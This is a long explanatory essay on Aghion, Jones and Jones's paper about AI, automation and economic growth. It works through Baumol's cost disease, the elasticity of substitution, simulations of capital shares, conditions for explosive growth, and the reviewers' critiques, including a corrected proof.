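# Aghion, Jones and Jones on artificial intelligence, economic growth and Baumol's cost disease

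## What puzzle did the paper set out to solve?

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a theoretical paper by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, examines how AI might change how fast output per person grows and how income is divided between workers and the owners of capital (machines, buildings and software). They treat AI as the newest stage of automation, which began at least 200 years ago. Their central idea is that growth depends less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

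Aghion, of the Collège de France, is the best known of the three. He and Peter Howitt built the theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products drive older ones out of the market. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) awarded them half of that year's Nobel prize in economics. Benjamin Jones, at Northwestern University, and Charles Jones, at Stanford, had both worked on why new ideas seem to get harder to find.

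Aghion and colleagues wrote the paper for a conference in Toronto in September 2017, the first that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation, held on the economics of AI. The programme, NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists their talk on the second morning, just before Mokyr's. They brought a draft marked "Preliminary and Incomplete". The working paper followed in October, and the final chapter came out in May 2019 in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The book's subtitle, *An Agenda*, also describes the paper fairly well, since Aghion and colleagues write that they "speculate" and that their main goal is to help shape future research. They attach no dates or probabilities to their scenarios, so citing the paper as a forecast of either slow or fast growth would be a mistake.

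Aghion, Jones and Jones model automation first in the production of goods and then in the production of ideas, and ask when growth could explode. They also look at industry data on capital shares and robots, and add an appendix in which very fast machine innovation discourages human research. Their discussion of firms is informal. They conjecture that AI will make products easier to copy, which may spur firms to innovate up to a point and discourage them beyond it. They also conjecture that firms that use a lot of AI will outsource more low-skill work but pay a higher premium to the low-skill workers they keep. The second conjecture is based on British data about firms that spend heavily on research, and nobody had yet checked it against data on AI use.

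### Two centuries of automation and a steady 2 percent

If AI is a continuation of past automation, any model of it has to fit what automation has done so far. Aghion and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the historical record then constrains the theory. It also gives them their puzzle, since the best-known regularities in that record of growth show no obvious trace of automation.

Nicholas Kaldor listed those regularities in 1961. Two of them matter here. The growth rate is roughly constant over long periods, and so is the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to the owners of capital. Charles Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, gives the American figures. Inflation-adjusted output per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, or about 2% a year on average. Growth averaged 1.76% between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23% between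 1929 and 2007. It sped up and slowed down within those periods (2.5% from 1950 to 1973, then 1.8% until 1995), but showed no lasting rise. The capital share averaged 34.2% between 1948 and 2000 and moved little.

Over the same years, electricity, engines and then computers took over much of what people used to do by hand or in their heads. It is hard to say how much of growth this automation accounts for. Much later, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti estimated the share at around half, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of an online seminar with them. In a later draft, *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Tonetti still warn that the numbers may change. Even if the share were much smaller, it would be puzzling that so much automation left the growth rate unchanged.

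The steadiness begins only around 1870. Jones reports that output per person in Western Europe and the United States combined grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820, 1.24% between 1820 and 1900, and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. Growth therefore accelerated sharply during the first decades of industrial machinery, and the puzzle is about what happened afterwards. The capital share has also stopped being stable, reaching 38.7% by 2012. Aghion and colleagues claim stability only for most of the twentieth century.

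### Zeira's model

The simplest model of automation does not match this record. It comes from Joseph Zeira's *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998), which was mainly about why some countries adopt machines and others do not, and how this widens the productivity gaps between them. Aghion and colleagues use a simplified version of the model.

Making output takes a number of tasks. Multiply the amounts of all the tasks together, each raised to an exponent that measures its importance, with the exponents adding up to one. A worker can do one unit of any task. Once somebody has automated a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. Now add up the exponents of the automated tasks and call the sum α. Up to a constant that does not matter, total output is

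Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and A is the general level of technology. If all tasks are equally important, α is simply the automated share, the fraction of tasks that capital performs. In a competitive market α is also the capital share.

To find long-run growth, let A grow at a rate g and keep the number of workers fixed. Output then grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital. If people invest a constant fraction of output, capital ends up growing at the same rate as output, so

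growth = g + α × growth, which gives growth = g/(1−α).

Dividing by 1−α acts as a multiplier. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again, in ever smaller rounds. If α is one third, the rounds add up to 1 + 1/3 + 1/9 + ..., or 1.5. Each round shrinks less when machines can do more of the tasks.

If g is 1.33% and α is one third, growth is 2% a year, which matches the American record for both growth and the capital share. Growth rises to 2.7% if α is one half and to 4% if α is two thirds. At 4%, output per person doubles in about 18 years instead of 35.

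Nothing like this happened in the twentieth century. Growth could have stayed at 2% while α rose to two thirds if g had halved to 0.67%, which would be a suspicious coincidence but not an impossible one. Even then, the capital share would have doubled to two thirds of income, and it did not. The rise in the capital share since 2000, from 34.2% to 38.7%, is not useful evidence for or against the model, because by the formula it adds only about 0.15 percentage points to growth, far too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

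Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo had proposed a solution in 2016. In their model, research can either automate an existing task or invent a new one that people then perform. Suppose an economy has 90 equally important tasks and machines do 30 of them. Engineers automate 10 more, while other inventors create 30 new tasks for people. Machines now do 40 of 120 tasks, which is still one third. The capital share and the growth rate stay constant even though automation continues.

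Aghion and colleagues call the creation of new tasks "one possible resolution" and do not dispute it. But this explanation depends on new tasks arriving at about the right pace and being done by people. Aghion and colleagues look for an explanation that does not require new tasks, in which labour keeps its income because the prices of the old tasks change.

### Baumol's cost disease

Aghion, Jones and Jones draw on William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), which divided the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work rises year after year in one sector, which includes manufacturing, but hardly rises in the other, because customers there are paying for the labour itself. Baumol's examples were teaching and live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of human work, and audiences would not welcome an attempt to use less.

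Manufacturers and schools hire from the same pool of workers, so their wages have to rise roughly in step. If productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2% a year, the cost of a manufactured good stays the same. A school has to match the higher wage but gets no more teaching for it, so the cost of a lesson rises by 2% a year, without limit. This happens even if the school is well run, because productivity growth in manufacturing pushes up its wages.

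Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It goes back to a study of the performing arts by Baumol and William Bowen (Gray, 2018).

The effect of uneven productivity growth on the whole economy's growth depends on how buyers react. If people insist on keeping the two kinds of output in the same proportion, workers have to move steadily into the slow sector. Under Baumol's formula, an economy that starts with half its workforce in each sector and 2% productivity growth in the fast one grows at 1% to begin with. After 35 years, two thirds of the workers are in the slow sector and growth is down to 0.66%. After a century, 88% of the workers are there and growth is 0.24%. Growth falls because the fast sector employs a shrinking share of the workforce, even though its own productivity still grows at 2%.

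Agriculture is the clearest historical case, though the example comes from Aghion and colleagues, not Baumol. Farm productivity rose enormously and food became cheap, but people did not eat many times as much. Agriculture's share of output has fallen towards zero, manufacturing's share is also falling in many countries, and a growing share of spending goes to services.

Some slow sectors shrink instead. Baumol also pointed to hand-made pottery and great country houses, which became so expensive that they nearly disappeared. Education became expensive too, but families kept paying for it. The difference is how easily people can do without each product, and the paper's argument depends on a numerical measure of this.

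### The elasticity of substitution

The number is the elasticity of substitution, written ε, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers use more of it, and the ratio of its quantity to the other's rises by ε percent. When ε is one, the extra quantity offsets the lower price, so each task keeps a fixed share of spending. Economists call this Cobb-Douglas production. When ε is above one, spending shifts towards the tasks that have become cheaper. The cost disease occurs when ε is below one, because spending then shifts towards the tasks that have stayed expensive.

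In Zeira's model, ε, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals one. A task therefore keeps its share of spending however cheap machines make it, so each newly automated task permanently raises the capital share. Aghion and colleagues make one crucial change by setting ε below one.

An example with two equally important groups of tasks shows how much this matters. Let the groups produce X₁ and X₂, and let total output be

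Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ε = 1/(1−ρ).

If ρ = −1, then ε is one half and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂). When both groups produce 1, output is 1. If machines raise the first group to 100 while the second stays at 1, output is 2/1.01, or 1.98. If the first group becomes infinite, output is 2. The table compares this with two easier cases, also with the second group at 1.

| Output of the first group | Total output, ε = 0.5 | Total output, ε = 1 | Total output, ε = 2 |
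|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Infinite | 2 | Infinite | Infinite |

In the first column, going from 1 to 10 adds 0.82 to output, and going from 10 to infinity adds only another 0.18. Aghion and colleagues call a task a weak link if it limits total output however much the economy produces of the others. Here the weak link is a set of tasks, the second group.

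As the first group produces more, its prices fall so far that spending shifts to the second group, the weak link. When both groups produce 1, each receives half of all spending. When the first produces 100 and the second still produces 1, the first receives about 1% and the second receives the other 99%. Improving the second group then raises output far more than improving the first. Doubling the first group's production from 100 to 200 raises output by half a percent, while doubling the second's from 1 to 2 raises output from 1.98 to 3.92.

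Computing is the standard real-world example. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones observes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but Jones points out that people must still decide which matrix to invert.

In the example, tasks never move between the two groups, but automation keeps shifting them from the second group to the first. Aghion and colleagues model the effects of this shift.

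## How can almost every task be automated without growth speeding up?

In a simple example, an economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers and 200 machines. Machines do 50 of the tasks and people do the other 50. Aghion and colleagues assume that capital and labour are spread evenly over their tasks, so each automated task gets four machines and each of the others gets two workers. If each machine and worker makes one unit, the automated tasks produce 4 units each and the others 2 each. With ε at one half, total output is 2/(1/4 + 1/2), or 2.67.

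The general version has an automated share β. Each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each remaining task gets L/(1−β) units of labour. Putting these amounts into the production function and collecting terms gives

Y = A·[β^(1−ρ)·K^ρ + (1−β)^(1−ρ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

When ρ = −1, ε is one half and this becomes Y = A/[β²/K + (1−β)²/L]. The example uses A = 1, β = 0.5, K = 2 and L = 1, where K and L are the numbers of machines and workers per task.

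The table shows what happens to the economy when engineers automate ten more tasks and when the number of machines later rises. The figures are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Automated tasks | Machines | Output | Capital share | Total wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 2.67 | 33% | 1.78 |
| 60 | 200 | 2.94 | 53% | 1.38 |
| 60 | 450 | 4.17 | 33% | 2.78 |

Automation alone raises output by 10%, but it also moves the spending on ten tasks from workers to the owners of machines, so total wages fall by 22%. More machines then make the automated tasks cheaper, and spending shifts away from them. The capital share falls back to a third, and wages end up well above where they started.

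Aghion and colleagues call this a race. The ratio of the capital share to the labour share is

(β/(1−β))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ.

More automation raises the first term, while more capital per worker lowers the second because ρ is negative. Either effect can be larger, depending on what drives automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones write that economists do not know enough to settle this, so they assume paths for β and work out what follows.

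### Why automation works like better labour

When machines take over the ten tasks, the 100 workers do 40 tasks instead of 50, so each of those tasks has 2.5 workers instead of 2. The 200 machines do 60 tasks instead of 50, so each of those has 3.33 machines instead of 4. Output rises only because each automated task already had more machines than each of the other tasks had workers. If it had fewer, further automation would reduce output.

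The formula can express both effects as changes in the number of units each worker and machine counts as. With ρ = −1, each worker counts as 1/(1−β)² units of labour and each machine as 1/β² units of capital. When the number of automated tasks rises from 50 to 60, a worker goes from 4 units to 6.25 and a machine from 4 to 2.78. Aghion and colleagues find this surprising, since one might expect automation to make capital more productive. Automation does give machines new uses, but it also spreads them over more tasks, and when ε is below one the second effect is larger. When ε is above one, the result reverses.

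This helps with an old difficulty in growth theory. A theorem by the economist Hirofumi Uzawa implies that, outside the Cobb-Douglas case, balanced growth requires technical progress to work as if it only made labour more productive. People make capital out of output, so capital can keep up with output by itself, but the number of workers cannot. Taken literally, the theorem suggests workers who get faster and faster beside machines that never change. Trammell (2023), in *Evaluation 2 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, calls that image absurd and praises the model for replacing it with something realistic. Machines do the changing, and the result still looks like better labour. (The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had asked two economists to evaluate the chapter.)

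As β approaches 1, a machine's count falls towards 1, while a worker's count rises without limit. Automation can therefore keep producing growth even when hardly any tasks are left to automate.

### The steady case

In their first simulation, Aghion and colleagues hold A constant, so automation is the only technical progress. Each year engineers automate a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. As long as θ is not too high, the growth rate approaches θ/(1−ε).

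With ε at one half and θ at 1%, growth is 2% a year. Each year, the number of tasks done by labour falls by 1% and each remaining one gets 1% more workers. Both changes ease the limit that these tasks put on output. Machines do 63% of tasks after 100 years and 95% after 300. The share of all tasks newly automated each year falls from 1% in the first year to 0.05% in year 300, but this is enough to keep growth at 2%.

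The capital share depends on investment. Suppose people invest 21% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year. For capital to grow at 2%, investment has to equal 7% of the capital stock, which happens when capital is three times output. The capital share then tends to (K/Y)^ρ, or one third, which is roughly where it settles in the paper's simulation.

The transition is slow. If capital starts at about three times output, the capital share is around 13% after 100 years and 30% after 300, while growth stays between about 1.8% and 2%. By year 300, people do 5% of the tasks and earn 70% of the income. Each of their tasks has twenty times as many workers as it had at the start, but these tasks still limit total output.

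### How fast is too fast?

All this requires a moderate pace of automation. If the automation rate θ is too high relative to investment, the capital share goes to one. The paper mentions this condition only in footnote 8, which credits Pascual Restrepo with working it out.

The threshold follows from the same numbers. If machines did everything, output would equal the capital stock. People would invest 21% of it and lose 5% to wear, so the economy would grow at 16%. Capital cannot grow faster than that for long. Effective labour grows at 2θ, so when θ is above 8%, it grows faster than capital, and capital becomes the input that limits growth. The next table is calculated from the paper's formulas, with ε at one half.

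| Remaining tasks automated each year | Years until machines do 95% of tasks | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 2% | 33% |
| 2% | 150 | 4% | 43% |
| 4% | 75 | 8% | 62% |
| 6% | 50 | 12% | 81% |
| 10% | 30 | 16% | 100% |

The pace in the last row is not necessarily bad for workers. Their share of income shrinks towards zero, but wages grow by 12% a year because output grows faster than the labour share falls.

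Growth stays at 2% in the model because θ, the rate at which engineers automate the remaining tasks, stays at 1%. If AI permanently doubled that rate, long-run growth would double too, so the model does not imply that AI will leave growth at 2%. But the automated share alone does not determine growth, and an economy in which machines do 95% of tasks need not grow any faster than one in which they do 63%.

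### What happens when machines also improve

If A is constant, engineers find new uses for machines but never build better ones. Aghion and colleagues admit this "seems too extreme". Farmers went from the plough to the tractor, then to the combine harvester and satellite guidance, and most of these changes made machines better at tasks they already did.

Their second simulation lets A grow at 2% a year and picks a path for β that holds the capital share constant for 150 years. One might expect this to give balanced growth, but growth accelerates. On such a path,

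growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital.

If capital kept pace with output, growth would be 2%/(1−β), where β is the share of tasks that machines do. That is 2.7% when machines do a quarter of tasks and 4% when they do half. Actual growth is somewhat lower because capital lags a little while growth is speeding up. The multiplier is the same as in Zeira's model, except that it depends on the automated share of tasks instead of the capital share, so growth can change even when the capital share is constant. The simulation stops automation after year 150, and the formulas imply that growth then drifts back towards 2% while the capital share declines.

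The third simulation switches automation on and off every 30 years, with A growing at 0.4% throughout. During the bursts, growth is high and the capital share rises. When automation pauses, growth drops at once but the capital share falls slowly, so for a while the economy has slow growth and a high capital share. Aghion and colleagues see a superficial resemblance to the recent United States. They also say that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, including a capital share that rises over time. Trammell is unimpressed, because it is unsurprising that fluctuating automation makes growth fluctuate.

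In the paper, balanced growth with nearly every task automated requires automation to be the only technical progress. When broad technical progress happens as well, growth, capital's share of income, or both tend to rise.

Aghion and colleagues write that sectors automated long ago, such as farming, take a declining share of spending along the steady path. Their formulas do not show this when A is constant. A task's share drops sharply when machines take it over, but it does not keep falling afterward. With the numbers above, the first third of tasks to be automated takes about 4% of spending in year 40, when machines have just finished taking it over, and about 11% in the long run. The model produces agriculture's long decline only if machines improve.

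The paper sketches a fix in which progress improves only the machines, not the workers. Better machines lower the capital share and automation raises it, so the two effects can cancel. In the opening example, suppose engineers automate the ten extra tasks and also make every machine 44% better. A machine then counts for exactly as much as before, while a worker counts for 56% more. Once the number of machines has also risen by 56%, to about 312, output is 56% higher and the capital share is back at one third. The 60 automated tasks now split the third of spending that 50 used to split, so each of the original 50 gets less, as farming did.

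Aghion and colleagues worried that such a precise balance was unlikely in practice, though they pointed to a 2017 model by Gene Grossman and colleagues in which something similar is the best choice. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu developed a solution in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their model, machines both take over new tasks and get better at old ones, and the combination can produce balanced growth even though all the progress is in machines.

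The simplest form of the repair cannot last forever. A machine's count falls only from 4 to 1 as β rises from one half to one, so machines that all improve equally could become at most four times as good before the balance failed. The repair can last longer if newly automated tasks start with poor machines, which is plausible because rising wages make even a poor machine worth using.

### Capital shares and robots

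The paper's evidence on capital shares is mixed. Aghion and colleagues show that the American capital share has risen since 2000 in many industries, including agriculture, construction, chemicals, motor vehicles, telecommunications and retail. Education, health and government are the main exceptions. Their capital shares fell a lot between 1950 and 1980 and have stayed flat or risen slightly since about 1990.

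Carmakers bought more than 56% of new industrial robots in 2014, while the next-largest buyer, the computer and electronics industry, bought under 12%. Carmaking should therefore be a good place to look for an effect of automation. In transport equipment, which includes cars, the capital share rose strongly over recent decades in the United States, France, Germany and Spain, but it has fallen since 1995 in Italy and Britain. By 2014 it was above 50% in the United States and around 20% in Britain, a gap that robots are unlikely to explain.

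Across American industries, Aghion and colleagues found little correlation between robot adoption and changes in the capital share from 2004 to 2014. They cite a more formal study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, covering 1993 to 2007, which also found no systematic link between robots and income shares, though robots were associated with higher labour productivity. Trammell counts this as support for the model, but it is weak support, because in the model the capital share can rise, fall or stay the same after automation, so almost any correlation would have fitted. Robots were also still a small part of the economy, and market power, weaker unions and the growth of very large firms were changing capital shares at the same time.

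Trammell's better argument concerns the long-run rise in the capital share. Aghion and colleagues treat a rising share as something to limit, because the share is constant under Kaldor's regularities. Trammell thinks the rise is real and that the model explains it well. The French economist Thomas Piketty documented that the capital share and the capital-output ratio have risen together. In a conventional model with a fixed β, that can happen only if ε is above one, and Piketty accepted this conclusion despite considerable other evidence that ε is below one.

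Automation removes the conflict. If the economy in the first table has 300 machines when it reaches 60 automated tasks, capital rises from 0.75 to 0.84 times output and the capital share rises from 33% to 43%, although ε is one half throughout. Someone who saw only the totals and assumed that β had not changed would wrongly infer that capital substitutes easily for labour.

The value of Trammell's explanation depends on whether the capital share has really risen, which the other evaluator doubts. Benzell (2023), in *Evaluation 1 of 'Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth'*, argues that the recent increase is in profits, which official figures combine with payments for capital. Firms may be earning more from market power, or from scarce inputs that complement automation. Benzell thinks it more likely that ε is below one and that the share going to physical capital has been falling. In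 that case, cheaper machine output would have lowered capital's share in recent decades by more than automation raised it, and there would be less of an increase for Trammell to explain.

### The fixed saving rate

Benzell mainly objects to the assumption that people always invest the same fraction of output, which standard theories of saving do not predict. In models with overlapping generations, the young save out of their wages and the old spend what they have saved. Automation moves income from young workers to old owners of capital, so the economy saves less. Benzell and co-authors found that in some cases the loss of saving outweighs the gain in productivity, so automation leaves later generations poorer, an outcome that a model with a fixed saving rate rules out by assumption.

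In the steady case, if investment fell from 21% of output to 14%, long-run growth would still be 2%, but capital would settle at twice output instead of three times, and output would be 25% lower than otherwise. The capital share would rise from a third to a half. The threshold for θ would fall from 8% to 4.5%, so a slower pace of automation would be enough to drive the labour share to zero. If saving comes out of wages, a lower labour share would reduce saving further.

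Aghion, Jones and Jones did not defend the assumption against this criticism in *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"* (2023). They wrote that the two evaluators "make many excellent points, and we agree with them all".

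## When would automation make growth explode?

In the model so far, new ideas arrive at a fixed rate set from outside. In practice, people find them, and an economy can invest extra output in more computers and laboratories, but not directly in more researchers. If machines do the research, this limit disappears. Better ideas then raise output, some of that output is invested in more machines, and those machines find more ideas.

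Aghion and colleagues ask when this loop runs away. They begin with a case in which people still make all the goods, so Y = A·L, and machines help only with research. The idea production function is

new ideas per year = A^φ × F(B·K, C·S)

where S is the number of researchers, and F combines research tasks in the same way as the earlier formula combined goods tasks. B and C are the number of units that each machine and each researcher counts as. With ε at one half, C is 1/(1−β)², where β is now the automated share of research tasks.

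The exponent φ measures how existing knowledge affects the production of new ideas. If φ is one, constant research effort produces constant percentage growth in knowledge. If φ is zero, constant effort produces the same number of new ideas each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. If φ is negative, constant effort produces fewer new ideas each year.

### Automating research bit by bit

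As long as capital per researcher keeps growing and ε is below one, researchers become the scarce input. New ideas then depend on A^φ·C·S, and when φ is below one the long-run growth rate of ideas is

g_A = (g_C + g_S)/(1−φ)

where g_C and g_S are the growth rates of C and S.

If engineers raise the automated share of research from 50% to 60% and then stop, C rises from 4 to 6.25 and stays there, so g_C returns to zero. If φ is −2, the stock of ideas is eventually 16% larger than it would have been, but it grows no faster.

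With continuous automation, C never stops growing. If engineers automate 0.5% of the remaining research tasks each year, C grows by 1% a year. If φ is one half, ideas then grow by 2% a year even if the number of researchers never changes. Without automation, the number of researchers would have to grow by 1% a year for ideas to grow that fast. Aghion and colleagues conclude that automation might sustain economic growth in place of population growth.

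This conclusion holds only if capital grows faster than effective research labour (C·S). Otherwise, machines become the scarce input. Aghion and colleagues write that the condition holds for a large class of parameter values, and a footnote gives φ above zero as an example. With a constant population, φ has to be above zero, so automation can fully replace population growth only if each advance makes the next one easier. If φ is −2, effective research labour outgrows the machines and growth fades towards zero, even if automation continues steadily.

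Trammell also finds this part incomplete because the paper takes the automation of research as given, though technology presumably drives it. Trammell notes that if it does, growth can even explode for some parameter values.

### Two kinds of explosion

Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of growth explosion. In Type I, growth rates rise without limit but stay finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date. They think that the writer Vernor Vinge was predicting Type II, and that Ray Kurzweil, who expects a singularity around 2045, was predicting Type I.

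The Type I case arises when machines do every task in the production of goods. Output is then A·K, and its growth rate is

g + s·A − δ

where g is the growth rate of A, s is the share of output invested and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With the earlier 21% and 5%, and A starting at 1, growth is 16% if technology stands still. If A grows by 1% a year, output growth starts at 17%, reaches 38% after 70 years and passes 80% after 140. Trammell adds that A does not need to grow exponentially. Any progress that continues without limit is enough.

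Type II arises most simply when machines do all the research and people still make the goods. New ideas per year are then K·A^φ. Capital roughly follows output, and output follows A, so this behaves much like

new ideas per year = A^(1+φ).

If φ is above zero, A becomes infinite after 1/(φ × the initial growth rate) years. The table uses φ = ½ and initial growth of 2%.

| Year | Growth rate of ideas | Stock of ideas (year 0 = 1) |
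|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4% | 4 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 |
| 100 | Infinite | Infinite |

For the first 50 years this looks like a modest acceleration. If φ is zero, growth stays constant, and if φ is negative, growth slows even though machines do all the research.

Trammell notes that endless exponential growth, like infinite output, is presumably impossible, yet economists still use the concept. The categories help identify the conditions under which growth would speed up, and how sharply.

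Futurists usually describe a different sequence, in which an AI first improves itself and then transforms the economy. Aghion and colleagues model this by applying the same equation to intelligence. If the rate of self-improvement rises more than proportionally with intelligence, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. Output need not become infinite too, because production also involves physical tasks. If cognitive and physical tasks are equally important and ε is one half, infinitely productive cognitive work only doubles output. Output would explode only if the superintelligence also raised productivity in physical tasks without limit. Aghion and colleagues analyze that case but doubt that its equations are right.

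### Can growth explode before machines do everything?

If ε is below one, automation cannot make growth explode as long as the automated share of tasks stays fixed below 100%, because the remaining human tasks limit output however many machines there are. If ε is above one in research, researchers are no longer essential, and ordinary investment makes growth explode under fairly general conditions, even without new automation. Aghion and colleagues take this result as a reason to think that ε is below one.

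The borderline case is Cobb-Douglas production, where ε equals one. Let α be the automated share in goods and β the automated share in research. Output is A^σ·K^α·L^(1−α), where σ measures how strongly ideas raise output, and new ideas per year are K^β·S^λ·A^φ, with L and S constant. The loop strength is

γ = [σ/(1−α)] × [β/(1−φ)].

The first bracket is the percentage by which capital eventually rises when the stock of ideas is 1% larger, and the second is the percentage by which ideas eventually rise when capital is 1% larger. If their product is above one, each round of feedback between capital and ideas is larger than the last, and growth explodes (Type II). If it is below one, the effect dies away.

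With σ = 1, fully automated research (β = 1) and φ = −2, γ is 1/[3(1−α)]. If a third of goods tasks are automated, γ is one half. It reaches one when α is 2/3, so growth explodes only if machines do more than two thirds of the tasks in making goods. The next table gives this threshold for other cases with σ = 1.

| Automated share of research | Threshold for α if φ = −2 | Threshold for α if φ = 0 |
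|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 75% |
| 50% | 83% | 50% |
| 100% | 67% | 0% |

These thresholds would be alarming if ε were one, but they don't apply if it is even slightly below one. In that case, growth would not explode even with 92% of tasks permanently automated.

### A wrong proof of a correct result

The condition γ > 1 is correct, but the published proof contained an error. Aghion and colleagues wanted to show that the square of the growth rate of ideas is always larger than A raised to a positive power, which would guarantee an explosion. They multiplied the growth rates of ideas and capital, replaced K with A wherever this made the expression smaller, and added the exponents. They wrote the total as γ−1, but it is actually σ+α+β+φ−3.

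If σ is 0.6 and the other three parameters are one half, γ is 1.2 and the exponent in the paper is 0.2, but the correct sum is −0.9. A^(−0.9) shrinks towards zero as A grows, so the inequality implies almost nothing about growth.

Trammell found the error and supplied a working proof. One author's website already had a copy of the chapter with five corrections, and Trammell's review found five more. None of them overturns a main conclusion, though Trammell warns that they make it harder to trust results one has not checked. The marked-up copy of the chapter now has the note "This last step is wrong" beside the original proof.

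Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, recalls suspecting that there was a cleaner argument and using the problem to test AI models. On December 13, 2025, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found one. It starts by replacing capital and ideas with k = K^(1−α) and a = A^(1−φ). Leaving aside wear on capital, the two equations become

dk/dt = c₁·a^n and da/dt = c₂·k^m

where c₁ and c₂ are constants, n = σ/(1−φ) and m = β/(1−α). The change of variables removes each quantity's diminishing returns to itself, so only the feedback between the two is left, and m × n is exactly γ.

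Eliminating k shows that da/dt eventually grows in proportion to a^η, with η = m(n+1)/(m+1). If η is above one, a becomes infinite in finite time, and η is above one exactly when γ is. In the example with σ = 0.6, η is 1.1. Wear on capital does not change this result, because it rises only in proportion to k while the feedback rises faster. Jones writes that he wishes he had come up with this argument himself in 2017.

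### The result that the paper never quite states

As α approaches one, σ/(1−α) grows without limit, so γ eventually exceeds one however negative φ is, provided machines do at least some of the research. If φ were −10 and research were fully automated (σ = 1), γ would exceed one once α passed 91%. When machines do everything, ε no longer matters either, because no human tasks are left to hold output back.

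Full automation of both goods and research therefore always causes a Type II explosion in this model. Fully automated production lets capital grow exponentially even with constant technology. Research effort then grows exponentially too, which is enough to keep ideas growing even if they get much harder to find, and better ideas make capital grow faster still. Trammell complains that this "could have been the paper's headline result", but that Aghion and colleagues never quite state it and instead end their discussion of explosions with obstacles.

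How explosive growth becomes under full automation depends on the theory of research. In a later essay, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell considers a rival theory in which there is a maximum speed at which anyone can improve a given product. For example, perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Full automation would then produce at most a Type I explosion. Trammell leans towards the view that ideas get harder to find, but is reluctant to dismiss a theory that many growth economists hold.

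### Do harder ideas prevent an explosion?

Aghion and colleagues raise the same difficulty with their own examples. Much of the evidence suggests that innovation is getting harder, and they give two possible reasons. Researchers may have to learn more and more before they reach the frontier, which might not be a problem for an AI that can absorb far more knowledge. Or the easy discoveries may be running out, in which case AI would be better at finding new ideas but would still have fewer left to find. A shortage of easy discoveries would also slow an AI that was trying to improve itself.

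The objection matters most when only research is automated. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a literature review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), uses an estimate by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and others that corresponds to φ of about −2, if doubling research effort doubles the flow of ideas. With a constant population, automating research alone would then not sustain exponential growth, let alone make growth explode. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth in ideas only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

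Automating production alone has a much larger and more reliable effect than automating research alone, because machines can then build more machines. Trammell and Korinek calculate that even if land kept 5% of income, long-run growth would rise more than tenfold. Aghion, Jones and Jones's examples might suggest the opposite, since automating goods production leads to the milder type of explosion and automating research to the more extreme one. But fast growth from automated production doesn't depend on φ being positive, as the extreme explosion does.

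Automated research could still matter a lot in the short run. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. That is roughly the number of human researchers in the world, and the stock of chips has been doubling about every ten months. A temporary surge in research could help engineers automate production sooner, which could make the faster growth last.

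The estimate of φ also comes from human research across the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek find that φ is around 0.8 for semiconductors alone, and they think it is above zero for AI software too. AI researchers might also cooperate better than people, or combine more ideas at once. These are reasons to doubt that the estimate of −2 applies to machines, but the figures for chips and software assume that neither industry benefits from progress elsewhere.

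### Does faster innovation discourage inventors?

The paper's appendix includes an incentive-based objection to explosive growth. Inventors do research because a patent will bring them profits until someone else replaces their product. If AI makes replacements come faster, human research may no longer be worth the effort.

In the appendix's model, innovation has two steps. A new general technology arrives at rate μ, without anyone directing research towards it. People then have to invent a product that uses it, and they succeed at rate λn, where n is the number of people doing research. Each completed innovation multiplies productivity by q, so average growth is

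ln q ÷ (1/μ + 1/λn).

AI raises μ. Aghion and colleagues write that as μ becomes infinite, human research "obviously" falls to zero and growth stops.

The appendix's equations do not imply this result. When a new technology arrives, the old patent holder keeps earning profits until somebody turns the technology into a product, which still takes people time. When μ is infinite, the research equation becomes the one from the basic model without AI, in which people do research as long as it is profitable.

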